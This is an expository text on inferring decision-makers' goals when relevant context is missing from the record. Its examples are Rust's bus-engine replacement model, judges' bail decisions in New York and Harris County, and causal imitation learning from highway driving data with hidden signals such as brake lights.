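Rust's main specification assumes that running costs rise linearly with mileage and uses a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. The estimated replacement cost was 11.73 for the newer buses and 10.08 for the 1975 buses, in units set by the spread of the shocks. Dividing the actual replacement cost by the estimated one gives a value of about $810 per unit for the newer buses. In those buses, an engine with 200,000 miles costs about $156 a month more to run than a new one. For the 1975 buses the difference is about $68 a month, which is consistent with the guess that costs rose faster on the newer buses.

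These figures depend heavily on the discount factor. If Zurcher had cared only about the current month, a single month's savings would have had to cover the cost of a replacement engine, so the same replacements would imply an extra running cost of about $5,000 a month at 200,000 miles on the newer buses. Rust's test rejected the hypothesis that he was this short-sighted for the newer buses at the 5 percent level, and narrowly failed to reject it for the 1975 buses. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the estimates and tests after resolving discrepancies in how the data had been processed. The estimates changed modestly, and the tests gave essentially the same results.

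### When the hidden context persists

Conditional independence is a strong assumption, as Rust acknowledged. An engine that is noisy this month will probably be noisy next month, and a bus on a hilly route may stay on it for years. Rust let costs differ between groups of buses but treated the buses within each group as alike. To make this more plausible, he chose groups in which the buses had similar monthly mileage.

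Suppose half the buses in a fleet of 1,000 run on hills and have a 0.5 chance of an engine replacement each period. The other half run on flat ground and have a 0.1 chance. Neither chance depends on the age of the engine. Each bus keeps the same route, but the record doesn't list the routes, so the route is a hidden type.

| Period | Hill buses not yet replaced | Flat buses not yet replaced | Replacement rate | Running cost a learner infers, relative to a new engine |
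|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 0.243 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 125 | 405 | 0.194 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 63 | 365 | 0.159 | −0.29 |

The rate falls because the hill buses get new engines first, leaving mostly flat buses still waiting. A learner who ignores types infers that replacement becomes less attractive with time. The last column shows the resulting inferred goal if the learner uses the soft-optimal model with a discount factor of 0.9 and assumes that a replacement costs the same at any age. Engines seem to get cheaper to run as they age, with an apparent saving that eventually reaches 0.55, although the true saving for each bus is zero.

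Economists call this spurious dynamics, as opposed to the true dynamics of an engine that wears out. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) describes distinguishing the two as an important challenge wherever individuals differ in lasting, unrecorded ways. In a real fleet the two can also offset each other, because engines may wear out while the most demanding buses drop out of the group, and the pooled replacement rate may then hardly change with age.

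### How repetition separates the types

The solution is to follow each bus beyond its first replacement. Over two periods, 13 percent of the buses get a new engine both times. If every bus had the same 0.3 chance of replacement each period, only 9 percent would. The excess shows that some buses are persistently different, but not how many or by how much. A fleet in which a fifth of the buses have a 0.7 chance and the rest a 0.2 chance would also have 30 percent of its buses getting new engines in each period and 13 percent in both.

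Data from a third period distinguishes the two fleets. In the original fleet, 6.3 percent of buses get a new engine in all three periods, compared with 7.5 percent in the alternative.

Three periods are needed because two supply fewer numbers than there are unknowns. Suppose there are two types of bus, and the replacement decisions for a bus are independent across periods, given its type. If each type's chance of replacement can vary from period to period, two periods leave five unknowns: the share of the first type and two chances for each type. Two yes-or-no decisions have four possible histories, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the record supplies only three free numbers. Three periods have eight histories, which supply seven free numbers for seven unknowns.

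When the chances are constant, as in the example, the solution is short. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the proportions of buses replaced in one given period, in two given periods and in all three. Compute

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) and d = s·m₁ − m₂.

The two chances are the solutions of t² − st + d = 0. Here m₁ = 0.3, m₂ = 0.13 and m₃ = 0.063, so s = 0.6 and d = 0.05, and the solutions are 0.5 and 0.1. The average of 0.3 then implies that half the buses are of each type. The learner now knows that there are two kinds of bus and how Zurcher treats each, but still doesn't know that the difference has to do with hills.

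Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The formula for s divides by m₂ − m₁², which is zero if the types behave alike. Or, if the workshop closed in the second period and no bus got a new engine, the learner would learn nothing about types from that period and would have only two useful periods left.

### The general conditions

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, work out when this approach succeeds with more types and with recorded circumstances, such as mileage, that also influence the choice. In the simplest case, these circumstances evolve the same way for every type. Three periods are then enough if the circumstances can take at least as many values as there are types, and if changes in them affect the types' choices differently enough.

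The second requirement is a rank condition. Each type's chances of replacement at low, medium and high mileage form a row of three numbers, and no row may be a weighted combination of the others. For example, the rows (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) fail because the third is the average of the first two. In any one period, buses of the third type have the same replacement rate at every mileage as an equal mix of the other two. If the third type's chance at high mileage were 0.9 instead, the condition would hold.

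Sometimes the previous choice directly affects the next one, for instance because switching is costly. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that six periods can then suffice, provided that the rules of behaviour don't change over time and only the most recent period matters. Among buses with the same observations in periods 1, 3 and 5, the observations in periods 2, 4 and 6 are independent given the type, so they can be used like observations from three independent periods.

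The weak point is the rank condition, which a learner can't test with the data, as Kasahara and Shimotsu themselves say. The condition concerns the behaviour of types that the learner has not yet separated.

A hidden context may also change over time, as when an engine develops a fault. Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum extended the theory to this case in 2012, for a hidden context that is a single number whose next value depends only on the previous period. Four periods of data are enough if the rules of change stay the same, and five are enough if they don't. Bunting (2023) points out in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that their result also requires hidden types to affect how the recorded state evolves, as well as what the agent chooses. The theorem could apply to hill buses if they also ran fewer miles a month, but not if Zurcher's decisions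 were the only difference.

### Estimating the types from a real record

Real records are finite, so the observed proportions never satisfy the equations exactly. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller published a widely used method in 2011. In its two-stage form, it works as follows:

1. Guess the share of each type and its choice probabilities.
2. For every bus, use its whole history to calculate the probability that it belongs to each type.
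3. Update the shares by averaging these probabilities over all buses. Update each type's choice probabilities by counting decisions, with each bus weighted by its probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
5. Infer each type's reward from its choice probabilities.

With the true values from the example, the probability of replacements in the first two periods and none in the third is 0.125 for a hill bus and 0.009 for a flat one. A bus with this history is therefore a hill bus with probability 0.93, and its decisions count mostly towards that type. A bus with no replacements in three periods has a 0.15 probability of being a hill bus, so three periods can be enough to learn how the types behave even when the type of many individual buses remains uncertain.

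The method is attractive because the learner doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for every guess about the types. But the result can depend on the starting guess, so researchers usually try several. If the learner starts with two identical types, each bus's probability of being a given type equals that type's share, and repeating the steps never separates the types.

### More than a few types

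The learner also has to decide how many types to allow. Applied researchers usually choose a small number, and in general the data give only a lower limit on the number of types. Real differences between individuals may not fall into a few groups.

Bunting proves that a learner can recover a continuous range of types, which may differ in several respects at once, if the model meets several conditions. The rewards must be linear in the recorded variables, at least one of which must vary continuously and affect the reward. The learner must know the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoff of one action. The recorded variables must also evolve smoothly and in the same way for all types. One application is to taxi drivers, who decide when to end a shift and may differ in how much they value extra earnings.

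Under these assumptions, choice probabilities are such smooth functions of the recorded variables that their values over a small range determine them everywhere. Over the full range, they vary so richly with type that two different distributions of types can't produce the same choices. The learner can then derive the rank condition of Kasahara and Shimotsu instead of assuming it. If the number of types is finite, the data also determine that number.

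This tradeoff seems worthwhile when the form of the reward is credible, but it still requires assumptions. Kasahara and Shimotsu let types influence behaviour in almost any way, but rely on a condition that nobody can check. Bunting restricts how types can matter so that the condition can be proved. The result therefore doesn't cover, for example, buses whose type affects how quickly they build up mileage.

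Aguirregabiria and colleagues compare histories in which the influence of type cancels out, so they don't need to estimate the types. In the fleet example, a bus with one replacement in three periods is equally likely to have had it in the first, second or third, whatever its type. Each of these three histories accounts for 10.3 percent of the fleet. If engine age affected the replacement decision, some of them would be more common than others. A learner can therefore tell that the falling replacement rate is spurious without knowing how many types there are or how they differ.

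The comparison is harder to construct when agents plan ahead, because type also affects how much they value the future. Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that some parts of the reward can still be identified, including certain switching costs, but that others can be identified only if the agent is short-sighted. They applied the method to Rust's buses. Its main limitation is that it doesn't recover the mix of types, which is generally needed to predict how a whole fleet would respond to a new policy.

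*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) considers people who choose at the same time whether to work and how much to spend. If workers spend more, it may be because working raises spending or because people who like spending are more inclined to work. With more than six observations per person, the learner can first separate lasting types of people. To handle passing tastes that affect both choices, the method uses work status in the previous period. Past status affects whether someone works now because changing jobs or leaving work is costly, but it should have no direct effect on current spending once current work status and type are taken into account.

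All these methods except the one-off case need repeated observations of the same individual. *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* (Kitamura and Laage, 2018) separates types from single observations using variation in a recorded covariate. Its basic result requires a numerical outcome whose random part is independent of that covariate, and a yes-or-no choice can't meet that requirement.

### When the types stay mixed

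Recording more buses can't always make up for short records. If the maintenance diary ended at each bus's first replacement, the learner would have only the falling rates in the table. Two types of bus, each with a constant chance of needing a new engine, would fit those rates, but so would a single type whose chance falls with age.

Types that behave similarly can be separated in theory, but doing so may require a very large record. If one type makes up a share a of the buses, and the two types have replacement chances p and q, double replacements exceed what identical buses would produce by a(1 − a)(p − q)². With equal shares and chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the excess is 0.04, and about 110 buses are enough to make it twice its standard error. With chances of 0.32 and 0.28, the excess is 0.0004, and about 1.1 million buses are needed. Differences that small may not matter much for predicting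 replacements over a few months, but they can still distort estimates of how behaviour changes with age.

If each type's chance of replacement is constant and no other circumstances are recorded, each additional type requires two more periods of data. With k types, there are k chances and k − 1 free shares to identify, or 2k − 1 unknowns. Each period adds only one new number, the proportion of buses replaced in every period so far. Two types therefore need three periods, three types need five, and ten types need 19. Variation in mileage can reduce the number of periods needed, but only if the types respond to it differently.

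Types that change unpredictably cause a different kind of failure. If the company reassigned routes at random every period, 30 percent of buses would get new engines each time, with no pattern in any bus's history. The route would then resemble one of Rust's independent shocks, but it would not have the distribution that the usual formula assumes. That formula puts the long-run advantage of keeping an engine at ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, whereas the true average over the two routes is 1.10. Hidden context that is independent over time is therefore harmless only if the learner is also right about its distribution.

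Less regular changes are a bigger problem. If the two halves of the fleet swap routes midway through the record, a learner that assumes each bus has a constant chance of replacement would find an average of 0.3 for every bus, and might conclude that there is only one type. The methods for changing contexts can help if the changes follow stable probabilities, but a one-off reorganisation does not follow them.

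### From each type's policy to its goal

Separating the types gives the learner a policy for each one, but each type's reward is still ambiguous because of potential shaping. Rust's model removes the ambiguity by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine has a running cost of zero. Shaping that varied with mileage would break the first assumption, and adding a constant would break the second.

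Both assumptions can be wrong for some types and right for others. The flat buses have a 0.1 chance of replacement at any age, so keeping the engine is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.20 more than replacing it. An engine may cost 2.20, or engines may be free under warranty but each replacement takes the bus off the road and loses 2.20 in fares. These explanations differ only by a constant added to both rewards, so they predict the same record.

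If the price of engines halves, the replacement rate on flat routes rises from 10 to 25 percent in the first case but stays at 10 percent in the second. Zurcher's cost figures helped to settle such questions in Madison. They came from his accounts, and recording more replacements could not have supplied them.

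## Bail decisions by judges who know more than the file

Rust assumed that Zurcher correctly predicted how his buses would wear, and had no breakdown data to check this. A judge deciding on bail also acts on a prediction, but court records show whether some of these predictions were right. A learner can use these records to test whether a judge's choices make sense, even though the judge saw things in the courtroom that are not in the file.

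Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In many states judges also weigh the danger to the public, but New York law asked them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Researchers have studied New York City's records of arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision about release. The files list each defendant's age, sex and race, the current charge, earlier arrests and convictions, and any missed court dates. They also have a code for the judge. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those they released failed to appear. (Some defendants stayed in jail because they could not pay the bail that the judge set, and researchers usually count them as detained.)

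The files don't show how much a judge minds a missed court date compared with jailing someone who would have turned up. They also omit what the judge learned in the courtroom, for example from the defendant's demeanour, and whether detained defendants would have appeared if released. The judge's decision determines which outcomes are missing, so the missing ones are not a random sample.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

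In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the files of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges released almost half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear. A judge who strongly dislikes jailing people might take such risks knowingly, so these releases may not be the mistakes they appear to be.

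The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones to find out whether judges rank defendants badly or are simply tolerant of risk. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so on average all judges saw similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants by risk, a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of the rest. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All the extra detainees could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third did. This suggests that judges rank defendants badly.

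In a simulation, detaining defendants in order of predicted risk reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed appearances.

These figures depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, but this can fail when judges act on information missing from the file. In their example, judges detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the file doesn't mention tattoos. The algorithm then learns only from young people without tattoos and treats those with tattoos as equally safe. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, raise the same problem with demeanour. In their tests on partly simulated bail data, however, an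 algorithm could often rank defendants well even when its estimates of their risk were biased.

In the 2017 working version of their paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a worst case, in which every defendant the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The reduction in missed appearances was still 58 percent as large as in the main simulation.

Comparing strict and lenient judges also requires assuming that, at any level of predicted risk, the defendants whom strict judges release are as risky on average as those whom lenient judges release. This assumption would fail if lenient judges were better at reading people. As a check, the researchers trained an algorithm only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. It predicted outcomes about equally well for defendants whom stricter judges had released, so the lenient judges were probably no better at reading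 people.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the file, then released defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. This rule did better than the judges. Whatever made judges depart from their usual practice in particular cases, including anything they saw in court, therefore seems to have done more harm than good on average. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish unrecorded facts that may help a judge's prediction, such as remorse, from noise such as fatigue. A learner therefore can't assume that unobserved context gave the judge a good reason for the decision.

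### Patterns of decisions that fit any goal

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies what a learner can conclude about one judge under much weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues need. They infer judges' errors from pooled decisions, which requires assuming that all judges have the same values and equally good private information, and that their values don't depend on the defendant. Rambachan's framework lets both values and private information differ between judges.

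Suppose the judge incurs a loss of a by releasing someone who then fails to appear, and a loss of b by detaining someone who would have appeared. Only the ratio of a to b affects the decision, so we can set a + b = 1. After seeing the file and the defendant, the judge believes the defendant would fail to appear with probability p. Release has an expected loss of pa and detention has an expected loss of (1 − p)b, so release is at least as good when p ≤ b. A judge with b = 0.3 therefore releases anyone whose risk is below 30 percent. These losses define the judge's reward function, and the learner's task is to infer b.

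The framework also requires accurate beliefs. Among defendants with the same file, the judge's probabilities must average out to the share who would fail to appear. Private information can raise or lower the judge's probability for an individual defendant, but it cannot change the average. Rambachan says a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted costs, private information and accurate beliefs could have produced the judge's decisions.

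Without further assumptions, a learner can almost never reach that conclusion. Suppose a judge often releases defendants with many missed court dates and often detains people with no record. If every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's costs, the judge may have a high b for the first group and a low b for the second. Those values would be strange, but they fit the decisions as long as the detained people in each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

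Assuming that b is the same for both groups does not help if the missing outcomes can take any value. For example, every detained person with a clean record might have been planning to flee, and the judge could tell. Rambachan proves that the decisions can be rationalised either by letting b differ between the groups or by leaving the missing outcomes unrestricted. The result is related to the impossibility of separating goals from errors using behaviour alone, but here the learner also has outcomes for everyone the judge released.

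### How a test becomes possible

A test needs assumptions about both the judge's values and the missing outcomes. For the judge's values, Rambachan uses an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's prediction but not those values. For example, the restriction might allow for a judge being more reluctant to detain people of one race, but assume that earlier missed court dates matter only because they help predict whether someone will appear. Researchers can defend such a restriction using the law or earlier research, or try several restrictions and see whether the answer changes.

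The near-random assignment of judges limits what the missing outcomes could be. Suppose lenient judges see 100 defendants with similar files and release 95, of whom 10 fail to appear. Even if all five detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total would be at most 15. A strict judge sees another 100 such defendants and releases 60, of whom five fail to appear. At most 10 of the 40 defendants this judge detained, or 25 percent, would then have failed to appear. The calculation requires the two kinds of judge to see similar defendants, but not to have the same values or private information.

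Suppose the same strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have worse records, and 35 percent of them fail to appear. If race is the only characteristic that may affect the costs, b must be the same for both groups. The judge released each person in the riskier group because p was at most b. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, those probabilities average 0.35, so b must be at least 0.35. The judge detained each of the 40 people in the safer group because p was at least b. Their probabilities average at most 0.25, so b must be at most 0.25.

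No value of b satisfies both conditions, and no private information can reconcile them, because the two averages already reflect whatever the judge saw in court. The judge could have done better by detaining more people from the riskier group and releasing more from the safer one, an error Rambachan calls a misranking.

The main theorem is that misrankings are the only evidence of error under these assumptions. A judge's decisions fit the model if and only if, for each race, the highest rate of failure to appear in any released group is no greater than the lowest upper limit on that rate for any detained group. If the decisions fit, the same numbers partially identify the judge's goal. For example, if the highest released rate is 20 percent and the lowest upper limit for a detained group is 30 percent, b can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3.

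### The results for New York judges

In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases, about 243,000 in all. Exact matching on the files was impractical because a simple coding of the recorded characteristics gave 134,062 combinations with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore used the decisions of other judges to train an algorithm that sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The test compared released defendants in the riskier five groups with detained defendants in the safer five.

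| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Judges failing the test | Judges failing after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The main finding, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the third row. The count of five judges is a cautious minimum, and the percentage is of these 25 busy judges, not all 265 in the sample. Letting the costs depend on the charge should make decisions easier to justify, yet more judges fail in the last row, presumably because the algorithm sorts defendants into different risk groups when it treats felonies separately.

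The judges who failed the test tended to underreact to the file, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All the largest misrankings involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest groups. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, add that every judge passes when the test covers only the middle groups. A learner inferring these judges' values therefore has more reason to trust their decisions about the middle groups than about the extremes.

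Rambachan then estimated how a weighted total of missed appearances and unnecessary detentions would change if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed, using the least favourable values for missing outcomes. Replacing these judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than their own decisions, and did up to 20 percent better for some weights. Replacing them for all defendants improved results for most weights but worsened results by up to 25 percent for others. Full replacement did no better than the judges, and sometimes worse, when an unnecessary detention counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a missed appearance. In that range, the chosen weights may have been close to the judges' own values, and what the judges saw in court may have helped them with defendants of middling risk.

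These percentages compare the worst case under the algorithm with the worst case under the judge, so they are not forecasts. They also assume that the algorithm makes the decision, although in practice judges can usually overrule it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms used to advise judges have so far had modest effects at most.

### What else could explain a failed test

A judge may fail the test because they predicted risk badly or because the exclusion restriction is false. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the New York files omit. Suppose many of the released defendants in the 35 percent group are single parents. They miss court more often because of childcare, and the judge is especially reluctant to jail them. The judge may then have predicted their risk perfectly and released them because b is higher for them. The judge would still fail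 the test, because it requires b to be the same for everyone of that race.

Unrecorded circumstances that affect only risk don't cause this problem, because they count as private information, which the test allows. Rambachan and Ludwig worry about circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to detain them, or that do the opposite on both counts.

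Judges might also have broader aims than the law allowed, such as preventing new crimes. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed appearance or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed the test. When they allowed for judges weighing missed appearances, violent crimes and other crimes differently, at least 20 percent still failed. Concern about crime therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, although other unrecorded aims might.

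Judges were assigned to cases almost at random, though perhaps not entirely. Rambachan found only small differences between the defendants of lenient and strict judges, but the differences were statistically significant for young Black defendants. Most of the largest misrankings also involved Black defendants, so this imbalance is a reason for some caution. The results also may not describe current practice, since New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

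### The reasons that judges wrote down

The New York files can't show what the judges saw in court. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, magistrates write down their reasons for bail decisions. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these notes in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* to investigate decisions they could not explain from the court database. They studied 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. Most cases were comparatively serious misdemeanours, since defendants in minor cases usually got a bond without a hearing.

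For each magistrate, the researchers found all the small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of questions about the file, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. They called a case unexplainable if all of these trees predicted the decision wrongly. About 18 percent of cases were unexplainable, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2 to 33 percent.

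The researchers read the notes for 100 of these cases and found three causes. Some forms contained errors, such as ticks for both a personal bond and cash bail. In other cases, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. In the remaining cases, the decision depended on details of the alleged offence. For example, the database listed two cases as the same class of family assault, but a man accused of slamming a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while a man accused of repeatedly punching his wife and hitting their three-month-old child did not.

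These causes have different consequences for a learner. A form error is not context, because the magistrate did not act on it. Knowing that a defendant was in custody elsewhere changes the prediction of whether he will appear next time, so it is the kind of private information that Rambachan's test allows. The severity of an assault may also change the prediction, but it probably changes how much the magistrate minds releasing the person too, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Magistrates in Texas may consider public safety, so the New York test is not necessarily wrong, but the example shows that unrecorded context can affect a judge's values as well as predictions.

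Manchanda and colleagues trace all 100 cases to these causes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most hearings probably reveal something that a database omits. It would help to know how often such details appear in the notes for cases that the trees predicted correctly. The 18 percent counts only decisions that look unusual given the file, so it doesn't measure how much information is missing.

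The researchers then removed the unexplainable cases and fitted one small tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of decisions, which they take as evidence that judges mostly follow simple rules. Removing those cases must explain part of this success, because they were exactly the ones that similar trees had got wrong. Before they were removed, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60 to 99 percent.

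The magistrates' rules also differed widely. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite predictions in 94 percent of cases. One of the two may be more reluctant to jail young people, or may think they are more likely to come back to court. The learner can't distinguish these explanations without data on whether released defendants came back.

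## Driving data that omit a signal the driver used

Drones that film highways from above record the position and speed of every car, but not the brake lights that drivers react to. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when a learner could drive as well as the people in such a recording. The learner has to choose actions itself, and it won't see the brake lights either. (Its task would be easier if it could see them once it started driving.)

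In the simplest case, the car in front brakes half the time, at random. The driver behind gets a reward of 1 for braking when the car in front brakes or continuing when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. An expert who sees the brake light always gets 1, but the record omits the light and shows only that the expert braked half the time. A learner that reproduces this frequency by tossing a coin chooses correctly half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. Any other policy that ignores the light, such as always braking, also averages 0.5.

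Inferring a reward doesn't help, because the equal frequencies make the driver seem indifferent between braking and not braking. Even a learner that knew the true reward would earn only 0.5, because it still couldn't see the light. Adding the recorded traffic may not help either. In Zhang and colleagues' own version, the light depends partly on the cars' positions and speeds. The expert still earns 1, while a learner that copies the expert's behaviour in each traffic situation earns 0.5.

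### Inverse reinforcement learning on the same drivers

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), shows how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong here even if the record includes the result of each action. The survey treats the problem as a game in which the learner proposes a policy and an imagined opponent picks the reward, among those the learner considers possible, under which that policy falls furthest behind the expert. The learner looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

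The game works well when no signal is hidden. Suppose a driver accelerates 90 percent of the time, and accelerating always produces the right distance to the car in front, while not accelerating never does. The learner knows that the right distance gives a positive reward α, but not how large α is. The driver's average reward is 0.9α, while always accelerating gives α, which is higher for any positive α.

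Suppose the right action depends on whether the car in front is slowing down, which it does half the time. The driver can tell from its tail light and accelerates only when it isn't slowing, so every recorded case ends at the right distance. Because the data omit the tail light, the learner calculates that accelerating and not accelerating both always work, and every policy appears to match the expert. The learner may choose to always accelerate, which produces the right distance only half the time.

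The learner assumed the correct reward, since the right distance is worth α, but it was wrong about the consequences of actions. A learner would make the same kind of mistake if it inferred from the trips of well-informed drivers that a bridge never causes delays.

### A test based on causal diagrams

Zhang and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when a learner can avoid such mistakes. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It specifies which variables may influence which, but not how strongly or in what direction. In the tail-light example, the diagram contains

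braking ← tail light → reward,

as well as an arrow from braking to the reward. The light affects the reward because it determines whether braking is the right choice.

In this test, called the π-backdoor criterion, the learner deletes all arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining path between action and reward reflects something other than the action's effect. It then looks for recorded variables, available before the action, that together block all these paths. Using a variable as an input blocks a path if the arrows run through the variable in one direction or if the variable is a common cause on that path. A path on which two arrows point into a variable is already blocked, and using that variable as an input opens the path.

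If such a set of recorded inputs exists, the learner can match the expert by copying how often the expert chose each action given those inputs. If none exists, no policy computed from the record is guaranteed to match the expert in every environment with that diagram. Zhang and colleagues prove both results for a single action. The tail-light diagram has no such set because only the light could block the path, and the record omits it.

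A missing signal is harmless if the record contains enough of its causes. In an example from Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a driver reacts to car horns, but the recording has no sound. Whether a horn sounds depends on the traffic ahead, behind and to the side, all of which the cameras capture. The relevant paths have the form

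action ← horn ← traffic → reward,

and the recorded traffic blocks them. The learner can work out what the driver would have done and earn 1, as the driver does. If the car has no side cameras, the path through the traffic to the side stays open. In the same example, every policy based on the other two views then earns 0.5.

In the first case, the learner can match the driver without knowing anything about the reward. It could just as easily match a driver who always did the wrong thing, so the criterion guarantees equal performance but doesn't identify the driver's goal or show that the driver drove well.

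### How an extra input can do harm

Giving the learner every recorded variable can mislead it, because an input that two other variables both affect can create a misleading connection between them. Suppose a driver brakes when the tail light ahead is on, which is half the time. The road is also icy half the time, independently of the light, but the driver doesn't know when. Braking on ice causes a skid, so the driver skids 25 percent of the time. The light affects skids only through the driver's braking. A car in the left lane brakes if the tail light is on or the road is icy, so its braking is an input of this kind.

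A learner that ignores the left-hand car and brakes half the time also skids in 25 percent of all cases. A learner that uses the left-hand car as an input finds that the driver braked in two thirds of the cases where that car braked, and copies this rate. The left-hand car always brakes on ice, so this learner brakes on ice two thirds of the time and skids in 33 percent of all cases. It predicts the driver's recorded actions better than the first learner but performs worse.

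Zhang and colleagues tested a diagram of this kind with data based on the drone recordings. They measured the distance between the learner's distribution of rewards and the expert's, which is zero when the two are identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left-hand car's braking.

### Several actions in a row

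When a task involves a sequence of actions, the learner's early mistakes can change the situations it faces later, but they can also become irrelevant. Suppose a driver hears a siren and changes lanes, then sees the ambulance and pulls over. The recording includes the ambulance but no sound, and only pulling over affects the reward. The learner can't time the lane change correctly, but it can still pull over at the right moment by watching for the ambulance.

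In this record, the lane change predicts pulling over just as well as the ambulance does. A learner that used the lane change as its input would fit the data perfectly but fail on the road, because its own lane changes are random. If ambulances come half the time and the learner changes lanes half the time, it would be right about pulling over only half the time.

Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to such cases by checking each action in turn, starting with the last. When they check an action, they replace the expert's later decision rules with the learner's. The action passes if its inputs block the misleading paths to the reward, or if it no longer affects the reward given what the learner will do later. The lane change passes for the second reason. They prove that the learner can match the expert if every action passes, and that no such guarantee is possible if no choice of inputs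 makes every action pass.

An older criterion, used for calculating the effects of a sequence of actions, does not guarantee that a learner can match the expert. Kumor and colleagues give a two-action example that satisfies the criterion, yet the expert always earns 1 and no learner can earn more than 0.5. The expert's first action depends on a hidden bit, and the reward depends on how the two actions combine. The learner can copy the rule for the second action, but its first action no longer depends on the bit.

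Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 10,000 randomly generated environments for each of four diagrams. With inputs chosen by the criterion, the average gap between learner and expert was about 0.05 percent or less in the three diagrams that passed, which is what sampling error alone would produce. In a diagram where a later action can repair an earlier mistake, the gap was 0.27 percent for a learner that used the recorded direct causes of the expert's actions, and 0.26 percent for one that used everything available. These losses are small, so most random environments seem much less sensitive to a hidden variable than the coin-toss example. Failing the criterion therefore makes a large loss possible but not necessarily likely.

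### Matching a measured result instead

When the criterion fails, the learner can sometimes use a recorded variable that lies between the action and the reward, which Zhang and colleagues call an imitation surrogate. The action must affect the reward only through this variable, so that a learner that reproduces the variable's distribution also reproduces the expert's performance.

For example, suppose a driver's braking affects the car's speed, the speed affects the gap to the car in front, and the reward depends only on the gap. The hidden tail light affects both the braking and the gap. The learner can't simply compare gaps after braking with gaps after not braking, because the driver braked in different circumstances. But if the light affects speed only through braking, the learner can calculate the effect in two stages:

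P(gap | do(braking = x)) = Σ P(speed | x) Σ P(gap | x', speed) P(x').

The notation do(braking = x) means that the learner sets the braking instead of observing what the driver chose. The outer sum is over speeds, and the inner sum is over the driver's possible braking choices x'. Averaging over x' removes the connection between the driver's choice and the hidden light.

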